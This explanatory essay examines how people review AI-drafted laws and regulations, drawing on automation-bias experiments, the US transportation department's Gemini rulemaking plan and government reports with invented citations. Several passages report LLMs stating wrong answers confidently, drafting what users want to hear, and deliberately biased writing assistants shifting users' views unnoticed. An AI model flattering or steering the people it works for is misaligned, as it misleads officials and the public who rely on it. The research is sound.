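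The reviewer then has to find out what the words cover. "Trader" may or may not include a website that only hosts other people's sales, and "supply" may or may not include renting. "Safe" is harder to pin down. Manfred Kohler, who has worked on EU product law for much of his career, discusses a similar rule, that businesses may sell only safe products, in *The Loophole* (2025), the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal for people who draft laws. He says the rule leaves open how likely a hazard must be before it counts, whether to measure this per use or per year, and whether the maker must allow for children playing with the product. For batteries, the reviewer would also ask about people who use the wrong charger. She can spot these questions, but the minister should answer them, because stricter answers make batteries more expensive.

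The cross-reference is quicker to check. Software can confirm that section 4 exists, but a person should read it, since it may define "safe" for some other purpose. The reviewer also has to find the cited study and decision, confirm that they exist, and read enough of them to know whether they support the note.

The clause doesn't mention the people it affects. Delivery riders may wear out batteries quickly and buy cheap replacements, and a small repair shop may be unable to pay for safety tests. To find out, the reviewer has to talk to riders and repairers, or to someone who has done so.

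Finally, she should ask what the bill leaves out, since reading the clause more slowly won't reveal it. The bill could have set a standard for chargers, paid people to hand in dangerous batteries, or required landlords to provide somewhere safe to charge them. It may also lack provisions its own approach needs, such as an inspector with the power to test batteries or a date by which shops must clear their old stock.

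### Why gaps are harder to find than mistakes

Roy Lee, who drafts laws in Guernsey, ran into this problem when he asked an LLM to write a law banning XL Bully dogs. He writes in the same Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel journal that the draft looked credible and he found no obvious errors, but "I could only check what the model had written, not what it had omitted".

A reviewer can see a wrong definition in a draft law and ask for a justification, but to find a missing provision, she has to work out what the law should contain, which is much of the work of drafting it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about lists of acceptable answers that LLMs write for tests. Models reviewing such lists caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In the paper's main tests, models answered without reasoning first,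 so systems that reason may do better.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference when LLMs checked medical notes against consultation transcripts. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and tried eight ways of using an LLM to score them. On a measure where a coin flip would score 0.5, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Performance improved when the LLM first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even the version that caught the most omissions flagged only 37% of the notes that had them. A ministry therefore can't solve the problem just by asking a second model whether anything is missing.

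The evidence about people is less clear. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot because they have to notice what is missing. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. Doctors may be better than LLMs at finding omissions because they know what such a note should contain.

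Reviewers don't always agree about what is missing from a document. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged 250 possible omissions that software had flagged in AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71. Reviewers of a bill could easily disagree more. A medical note can be checked against what the doctor and patient said, but there is no similar record of what a battery law ought to contain, and people who disagree about the policy will disagree about what is missing.

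### Making the choices before the draft exists

The minister can give the reviewer something to check the draft against by making the main policy choices before drafting begins and writing them down. If she has decided that the law should cover private sales, the reviewer can look for them in the draft and will notice if they aren't there. Looking for a particular item is much easier than asking whether anything is missing.

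An LLM can help list the choices. Lee asked 12 models which policy questions he would need to settle before drafting a law on citizens' assemblies, where members of the public deliberate on an issue. Their combined answers covered 71 topics that he thought might merit a provision. The best model's answer covered 42 of them and the worst model's covered 25. He turned the results into 65 questions, such as how to choose the members and how to protect them from lobbyists. This took about two days, whereas a similar list for a postal law had taken him six weeks about 15 years earlier.

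The models dated from 2024, so newer ones might each find more topics. But the 71 topics were only those that at least one model had raised, so a topic that all 12 missed would not have counted against any of them. Lee had no time to compare the topics with a list he had researched himself. He also observed that the long list of questions had not made him much wiser about citizens' assemblies. Someone who knows the subject should therefore add to the list, and the minister still has to answer the questions.

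Making the policy choice before seeing the AI's draft also protects the reviewer's judgement. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a computer's high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to rate him as high-risk herself, because the score draws her attention to evidence that fits it. One remedy they discuss is to show people the system's output only after they have decided for themselves. An official who has already considered whether to regulate chargers or batteries can ask why the draft regulates batteries. If she sees the draft first, she may spend all her time improving the battery clause.

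The minister doesn't have to settle the whole policy before drafting begins. Writing a law, like writing a judge's opinion, can expose problems that nobody foresaw. If the draft raises a new question, such as whether the rule should cover rented bikes, the official can take it back to her and record the answer. The danger is that the model writes a definition that settles the question, and nobody notices that there was a choice.

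### How much text can people check?

All this takes time, and an LLM can produce drafts much faster than people can review them. Ascher proposes three tests for agencies, based on how a good manager supervises junior staff:

- The agency should produce no more AI text than its staff can properly evaluate.
- Scrutiny should increase with the cost of a mistake, so that text which shapes the substance of a rule might need a further check by senior staff.
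- The agency should not use an LLM where checking its answer would take about as much effort as doing the work, or more.

He illustrates the last test with legal research. If an LLM concludes that a rule is consistent with a particular case, the answer is useful because a lawyer can read the case and decide whether she agrees. But if it concludes that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent, she can't confirm this without searching the precedents herself, so the answer saves her little work unless she is willing to trust it.

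The test depends on how the official phrases the question. She could instead ask the LLM to find cases that conflict with the rule. She can check each case it returns, and finding a single real conflict may save the agency from losing in court. But if the LLM finds none, she has learned little, and she shouldn't write in the preamble that none exist.

New Zealand's trial of AI-drafted explanatory notes seems to pass Ascher's test. According to Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries*, the drafting office limited the trial to bills that amend an existing Act. The tool compares the bill with that Act, and the drafter can check each paragraph of the resulting note against the clause it describes.

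Ascher is unsure whether summaries of public comments pass the test. Staff may have to read all the comments to be certain that a summary hasn't left out an important objection, which is the work the agency wanted to avoid. He suggests trying the tool on past rules whose comments staff have already analysed, or comparing its summary with a sample of comments that staff independently consider significant.

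A random sample can show that a tool is usually accurate, but it is much less useful for finding rare objections, including one that could lose officials a case. If 30 of 50,000 responses raise an important problem and officials read 500 chosen at random, they have about a 26% chance of seeing even one of the 30. For a 95% chance, they would have to read nearly 5,000.

Reviewers' time limits how many drafts an office can check properly. In a hypothetical drafting office, five reviewers each have 30 hours a week for checking, or 150 hours in total. If a proper check takes 50 hours, the office can clear three drafts a week. If it must clear 12, each draft gets 12.5 hours, a quarter of what it needs.

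A reviewer who is short of time will probably cut some parts of the check more than others. She is likely to start with cross-references and citations, because checking them produces definite results quickly. If that takes 12 hours, she has half an hour left to find out about delivery riders and think of other ways to prevent fires. Her report may still look thorough because it will list the mistakes she corrected.

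If the office required 50 hours of checking for each draft, its backlog would grow by nine drafts a week. Checking all 12 properly would take 600 hours a week, or 20 reviewers. Otherwise the office would have to accept fewer drafts or make each check four times as fast. Better tools might speed up citation checks, but they seem unlikely to shorten a conversation with a repair shop by that much.

Ascher's second test allows a compromise. If only two of the 12 drafts could do serious harm, the office could spend 50 hours on each of those and five on each of the others. This is reasonable as long as somebody can sort the drafts correctly before anyone has read them closely. The spending bill's definition of "state", for example, might well have seemed to need only five hours of review.

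## How well do people check AI output?

A reviewer with the sources, the time and the power to change a draft may still miss its flaws. Psychologists studied this problem long before LLMs, mostly by giving people computer advice that was sometimes wrong and counting how often they noticed the errors. None of the studies cited here had legislators review an AI-drafted bill. Their participants include recruiters, police officers, consultants and law students, and some findings apply to lawmaking much better than others.

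### Automation bias before chatbots

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. People make *errors of commission* when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and *errors of omission* when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An official who keeps an LLM's wrong definition of "state" in a bill makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a missing start date because a checking tool gave no warning.

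*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews earlier research and finds automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. It concludes that training or instructions could not prevent this bias. It also finds that people become complacent, meaning they stop paying enough attention to an automated system, when other tasks compete for their attention. Practice alone does not eliminate this complacency.

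Much of this research concerned cockpits and control rooms, where people must react quickly. A parliamentary lawyer usually has hours or days and can look things up, so she should do better. But people in a legislature often handle several tasks at once, especially at the end of a session. The finding about teams is also worrying, because lawmaking relies on several people reviewing the same text.

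### Advice that people already agree with

More recent experiments on public decisions suggest that people are choosier about which advice they follow. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. In one, 605 people saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm did not defer to it more than those told that it came from a human expert. Another experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*.

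They then tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. If so, officials can learn to be careful, but it may take a national scandal to prompt them. The experiments also set a fairly low bar, because they show only that people trusted an algorithm no more than an expert, and people may not have checked either properly.

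In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers advice from a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on what professionals do with advice they know may be biased. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how well a chosen applicant added up numbers or how much of a loan the applicant repaid. About a third decided without AI advice. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair"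 AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw them from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the EU Policy Lab, found that professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men. The Lab concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

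But the professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned significantly more money by following the AI every time, and those who had its advice earned no more than those who did not. The AI's advantage may be inflated, since the researchers seem to have trained it on the same applicants it then graded. Still, the professionals let a biased system influence them while ignoring much of its useful advice, so distrust of AI doesn't by itself make someone a good reviewer.

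These experiments used predictions about people, which an official accepts or rejects as a whole. A draft bill contains hundreds of choices, and the drafter's own instructions shape most of them. That makes selective adherence a bigger concern in drafting. An LLM that tends to produce what users want will write a draft that fits the official's expectations, and she is least likely to question advice that confirms them. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, participants also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A government lawyer who knows what her minister wants is in a similar position.

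### Checking text that an LLM wrote

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a legal reviewer's work in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A creditor can ask a court for a default judgment when the person it sued over a debt doesn't respond. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant, based on GPT-4.1, that gives a recommendation on whether each requirement is met and links to the supporting passages in the file.

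In one experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 case files, averaging about 55 pages, with up to ten minutes for each. Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

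On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The exception was whether the creditor asked for more than it had claimed in its original complaint. On this requirement, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time, students with it 91%, and unaided students 90%. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 such defects, while unaided students caught 11, but by a rough calculation the assisted students also rejected about 18 valid requests.

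Those accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well people catch errors, because most of the cases had no defect. A student who approved everything without opening a file would have scored 91% on the same requirement. For lawmaking, the number of serious defects that get through matters more. Only 11 of the reviews involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Unaided students caught eight of these and assisted students nine. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant with citations can save time without making reviewers miss more errors, but it shows little about rare and serious ones.

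The unaided students also did better than the court had. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although the researchers found serious defects in six. The students had more than twice as much time per case as the court, and they had a checklist of the requirements, which court staff do not normally use. The extra time and the checklist may have helped as much as the AI did.

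The results probably apply to checking a bill's cross-references, which is much like checking whether a date appears in a file. We cannot infer from them whether a reviewer would notice that a battery law should cover second-hand sales. The participants were also students new to the work, and an experienced lawyer might use the assistant better or get bored with it sooner.

Worledge and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on legal work. In a study with 59 participants, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students GPT-4 for drafting assignments and found large time savings with little or no change in quality. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students work with legal complaints. Software that highlighted important passages cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting directs readers to the original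 text, which a summary makes it easy to skip. For a legislature, this suggests marking the clauses of a bill that deserve a member's attention instead of summarizing the bill for her.

An experiment with consultants is closer to the work of policy analysts. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked staff at the Boston Consulting Group to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI answered correctly, compared with about 70% of those given GPT-4 and about 60% of those given both GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. Current models might well solve that task, but they make other mistakes. The experiment suggests that a persuasive wrong answer from AI can make skilled professionals do worse than they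 would on their own.

In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, and there were gains in tasks where they created something. The pair also tended to do better than either one alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that someone who knows more than the AI can tell when to overrule it. If so, human reviewers will add less accuracy as models improve, at least on questions with a right answer. None of these experiments measured how well people decide questions without one, such as whether a battery law should put small repair shops out of business.

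Reviewers who check only the points on which a model seems unsure can miss errors that it states confidently. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked chatbots questions about Indian contract law, including rules that the legislature had since amended, and measured how often each gave a wrong answer with high confidence. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied the old rule, yet it rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Relying on outdated rules is a particular problem in lawmaking, because a bill that amends a statute has to start from the statute's current text.

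None of the studies cited here tested how well civil servants or policy analysts check LLM-written text. A survey of public-sector workers in several countries, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), gives some idea of their working conditions. Most use of tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot came from workers adopting them individually. Frontline staff used generative AI at least as much as others but knew less about the rules for it. Unlike the Los Angeles students, few of them are likely to have training in the task, a checklist, and a tool that links every answer to its source.

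### What makes people check better

Explanations from an AI system can make people trust its wrong answers more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing the research, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. That fits the Los Angeles experiment, where a click took the student to the relevant page. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after an explanation of how it worked.

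People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but the protection is only partial. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had biased. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Judging faces is quick and has little to do with law, and an official who has thought about a policy for a month should be harder to sway. If she does change her decision after seeing the AI's draft, a colleague can at least see the change and ask why, as long as she wrote the decision down first.

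The evidence that training helps is weak. Parasuraman and Manzey thought it could not prevent automation bias, and the consultants who received training did worse. Both groups of law students had the same training, so we can't tell from that experiment whether it helped. Better feedback may be more promising. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and lawmakers may wait years to find out about theirs.

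A drafting office could get feedback on its reviewers' checking by planting known errors in drafts and recording which ones they find. Airports do something similar when software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The office would learn its reviewers' real catch rate and which kinds of error they miss, but it would have to keep a careful list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards. It would need to plant missing provisions as well as wrong ones, or reviewers would mainly get better at finding surface errors such as typos.

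### When the draft changes the reviewer's mind

An AI tool can also influence what a person thinks the law should do, even if every sentence in the draft is true and every clause works as written.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text arguing for one side. Independent judges then assessed the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their views. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Patricia Waldron, 2023) reports that, compared with people who wrote alone, those with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

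In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and by analysing the logs of 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused, often to work out what to say next. She then stopped thinking about her own point and started judging the suggestion. If she broadly agreed with it, or just didn't disagree, she tended to keep it and adapt it to her own experience. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

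In the logs, too, people wrote more about a topic when they saw more suggestions on it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt in full control because they could always change the text later. Politicians who use AI offer much the same assurance when they say that a human makes the final decision. These writers could delete a sentence, but they seldom felt a need to because they agreed with it.

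Newer experiments used questions closer to legislation. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* reproduces the abstract of a March 2026 *Science Advances* paper, which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position the AI assistant's suggestions favoured. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, but the only source for that figure is a news aggregator, Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants described the biased suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", The Transmitter reports. Warning people about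 the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

A reviewer whose view has shifted in this way cannot discover the shift by rereading the draft, because she judges policy choices against her own view of what the law should do, which the tool has changed. Suppose she rates how strictly a law should treat battery sellers from 1 to 5, and objects to any clause more than 1.5 points from her own view. If she starts at 2.3 and the clause is at 4, the gap is 1.7 and she would object. If working with the tool moves her to 2.8, the gap falls to 1.2 and she approves the clause, even if she is as careful as before. This problem does not arise with an invented court case, because whether a case exists does not depend on her views.

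An official can have good reason to change her mind while writing with an AI assistant, since a suggestion may contain a good argument, and officials change their views after talking to colleagues too. But an official usually knows when a colleague has persuaded her, and can tell the minister. Participants mostly didn't notice the assistant's influence, so they could not have reported it. If many officials use the same model, it could also push them all in the same direction, whereas the influence of colleagues with different opinions would partly cancel out.

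The experiments probably overstate the risk from ordinary tools, because the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided and the participants were writing short opinion pieces with no minister's instructions to follow. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions made while people were writing changed their opinions more than ready-made arguments did. A member who reads a finished bill may therefore be less influenced than the aide who wrote it with AI. The aide is a poor choice as the bill's only reviewer, and so is a colleague who used the same tool on the same question. Someone who hasn't used the tool can still notice where the draft departs from the minister's instructions, particularly if the minister wrote her choices down first.

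### What another reviewer adds

When one person misses errors, the usual solution is to have someone else check too. This helps less if both people tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose a draft has 20 errors and a reviewer catches 60% of them. She finds 12 and leaves 8. If a second reviewer also catches 60%, and his misses are independent of hers, he finds 4.8 of the remaining 8 on average and leaves 3.2. But he may tend to miss the same errors she did. If he catches only 20% of what she left, he finds 1.6 on average, so the two reviews together catch 13.6 errors, slightly more than the 12 she caught alone.

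The 20% is an assumption, but a figure like it can arise even when reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors are easy, such as broken cross-references, and each reviewer catches 90% of those. The other 8 are hard, such as missing provisions, and each reviewer catches 15%. The first reviewer still catches 12 errors, or 60%. But of the 8 she misses, 6.8 are hard, so an equally good colleague will find only about 2.1 of the 8.

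| Average errors left, out of 20 | After one reviewer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are unrelated | 8.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Some errors are harder than others | 8.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Each later reviewer catches 20% of what is left | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 |

Reviewers who read the same AI summary or use the same checking tool will miss even more of the same errors. So will reviewers who each assume that someone else has checked properly.

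A second reviewer who is weaker overall but good at different things can therefore be a better choice. A fire inspector who knows little about drafting might catch only 30% of the easy errors, but half of the hard ones because he has seen enough battery fires to recognize them. On a fresh draft he would find 7.6 of the 20 errors, compared with the lawyer's 12. Reading after the lawyer, he would find about 3.8 of the 8 she missed, leaving 4.2, while a second lawyer would leave 5.9.

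## When does review of AI-drafted law become a formality?

Experiments on checking fix the number of cases and the time for each, but in a ministry, managers decide how many drafts a reviewer gets, how long she has, and whether anyone thanks her for finding a fault. Even without meaning to, they can make these conditions so bad that she approves text she hasn't examined, though the rules still require her to review it.

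### A draft rule in 20 minutes

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use its version of Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department regulates many areas of transport, including aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees.

A month earlier, a presenter had shown the tool to more than 100 staff, including senior lawyers and division heads. One attendee recalled him saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. Another recalled him calling most of the text in a preamble "word salad". He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords, and got something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. According to one employee, the document seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations,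 which is the part people have to obey.

At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini, according to notes that ProPublica reviewed. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days, though complex rules can take months or years. He also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," according to the notes.

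If Gemini wrote a first draft in 20 minutes and the department's engineers and lawyers spent the rest of the 30 days testing it, they might examine it more closely than if they also had to write it. But "flooding the zone" means using the saved time to issue more rules, and Gemini can produce drafts much faster than people can review them.

The department also has fewer people to review drafts. Since President Trump returned to office, it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* describes the administration as working at cross-purposes by cutting staff while pursuing ambitious regulatory goals. An employee who remembers why the department rejected an idea fifteen years ago can object when it reappears in a Gemini draft. A replacement who doesn't know that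 history may see nothing wrong with the idea and approve it, and that approval will count just as much as the experienced employee's would have.

One employee who saw the demonstration concluded that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". Proofreaders are expected to correct errors such as a wrong section number, not to check whether the rule covers the right trains. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that the duty to give reasons requires a proper check of the reasoning, and that this could take as much human effort as an ordinary rulemaking. If courts agree with him, a lawful version of the plan would save much less time than Zerzan hoped.

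The plan may also be less advanced than it sounded. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear", but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". After the department's own review, a proposed rule also normally goes to the White House and then to the public for comment. But those checks could weaken at the same time. The White House would have more rules to read, and the department already uses AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

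### What the department has done since

A department employee told ProPublica that staff had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was still unpublished. Nobody appears to have publicly identified that rule since, or any published rule that came out of the plan. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists summer 2026 proposals on subjects such as emergency medical kits and pilots with diabetes, but gives only their titles, dates and comment deadlines. The AI-drafted rule could be on the list, or the agency could have abandoned it.

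Ascher notes that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI in rulemaking. He suggests that people ask for disclosure when they comment on a proposed rule, because the agency would probably have to give a reasoned response to their arguments.

The procedures the department adopted in April 2026 sound quite different from Zerzan's remarks. *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) says that the department does its best work with robust public input, the best available data, and sound law and economics. A rule that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year now needs an extra round of public notice. A repeal that saves companies money would apparently escape this requirement, unless the department counted any additional accidents as a cost. The department must also identify at least ten existing burdens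 to revoke for each significant new regulation, as a presidential order requires. It has to give reasons for repealing a rule too, so this requirement adds to the pressure on the remaining staff.

A separate AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. In principle, this rules out publishing text that nobody has read, but the policy sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't explain what validating a rule involves. The published copy carries the signature of the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, below an effective date of "JULY XX, 2026". The unfilled date is harmless, and people left blanks in documents long before AI, but it illustrates why a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the text.

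### The plan to repeal half of all regulations

The Transportation plan followed a more ambitious one from DOGE. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation about an AI tool that would go through some 200,000 federal regulations and pick out about 100,000 to eliminate by January 2026. The tool would also write the paperwork ("Writing is automated", according to the presentation), leaving lawyers to edit it.

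According to the presentation, the housing department used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it to write all of its deregulations. A housing department employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, including misreading correctly worded regulations. The White House said it had not approved any single plan. By the end of January 2026, far fewer than half of federal regulations had been eliminated.

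AI could still be useful for this kind of work. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that a tool can search far more text than staff could for rules that duplicate each other or depart from their statutes, which would show staff where to concentrate. The foundation, which favours deregulation, concedes that a court might strike down a final rule full of errors, even minor ones. Besides places to look, DOGE's version would have given reviewers the conclusion, the document announcing it, and a target they could meet only by accepting most of its conclusions.

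The cancelled humanities grants show what can happen under such pressure. ChatGPT flagged a grant to a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience" for visitors. Ascher writes that DOGE adopted such outputs wholesale. Anyone who read the museum's description could have seen that the word "inclusive" was weak evidence for what DOGE was trying to find out.

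### Why reviewers stop objecting

Suppose a reviewer has doubts about a draft on day 28 of a 30-day schedule. If she approves it, the department meets its deadline, and a fault may not come to light until she has changed jobs. If she objects, her colleagues see the delay that week and know she caused it. Justin Ubert, a technology official at the Federal Transit Administration, told an AI summit that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, according to ProPublica. He predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Officials who think this way will see a reviewer who holds up a draft as the kind of delay AI was meant to remove.

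Objecting also takes much more work than approving. In 2026 the European Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's legal experts needed two days to show that it was wrong, according to TechCentral.ie. Staff there also see more and more AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist. Those are fairly easy to catch because a search finds nothing, but bad advice about a real law is harder, since the experts have to work out the right answer and then persuade a politician who already has a confidently worded one. Members don't have to disclose that they used AI for an amendment, so the experts can't tell in advance which amendments need extra care.

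The US House's drafting lawyers often rewrite AI-written bills. 1news.az reports that their former head, Wade Ballou, told Politico that AI often misses whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a tax deduction or a grant. The difference decides who benefits, since a deduction is worth nothing to someone who owes no tax. The lawyers can ask the people who brought the draft what they want, but some of those people struggle to explain what the text is supposed to achieve, according to Al Bayan's *«هلوسة» الذكاء الاصطناعي تغرق الكونغرس الأمريكي.. قوانين بأخطاء فادحة*. The lawyers' review is far from a formality, but it depends on their having time to rewrite. If the number of such drafts keeps growing and the number of lawyers doesn't, they will have to start skimming.

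Reviewers may also lose the ability to object. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle the situations the machine can't, but takes away the daily practice that would prepare them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

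Drafting skills probably fade more slowly than the ability to spot something on a screen, though nobody seems to have measured this. The greater risk is that new staff never learn to draft. Experienced lawyers can often sense that a bill lacks an enforcement clause because they have written dozens of bills. Someone who has only edited Gemini's drafts may not develop that sense. An office could protect it by having junior lawyers draft some bills without AI, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. But those bills would take longer, and a manager with a 30-day target would be tempted to drop the practice.

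### Citations that nobody looked up

Invented sources are useful evidence about review, because looking up a citation is one of the easiest checks. If a government publishes a reference to a study that doesn't exist, either nobody looked for the study or nobody acted on the result. Several governments have published such references since 2025, although AI use wasn't confirmed in every case.

The best-known case is the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, which a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies cited in the report did not exist. The Washington Post then found that some URLs in the report's references contained "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's software. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the document. The government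 did not confirm that anyone had used AI, but the markers are strong evidence that someone did.

In August 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 418-page education accord, a ten-year plan for its schools and universities. CBC found at least 15 citations to sources that appeared not to exist. One, for a film, matched a made-up example in a university's citation guide. Outside academics suspected a chatbot had produced the references, but nobody had confirmed this when the story broke.

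Two reports by the consulting firm Deloitte are clearer cases. The same province had paid the firm almost C$1.6 million for a health staffing plan that also contained false citations. Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of research citations but not to write the report. In Australia, Deloitte partly refunded its fee of roughly A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises welfare recipients, after an academic found invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model.

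None of these documents was a law, although governments commissioned them to guide policy. The closest case to lawmaking is the US health department's policy on teen pregnancy grants, which contained apparently invented citations. A judge blocked the policy in August 2026 but did not find that AI had produced them. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) points out that the citations appeared where the law required evidence. An official who needs a study to justify a decision she has already made is the person most likely to ask a chatbot for one, and she has little reason to check the result closely.

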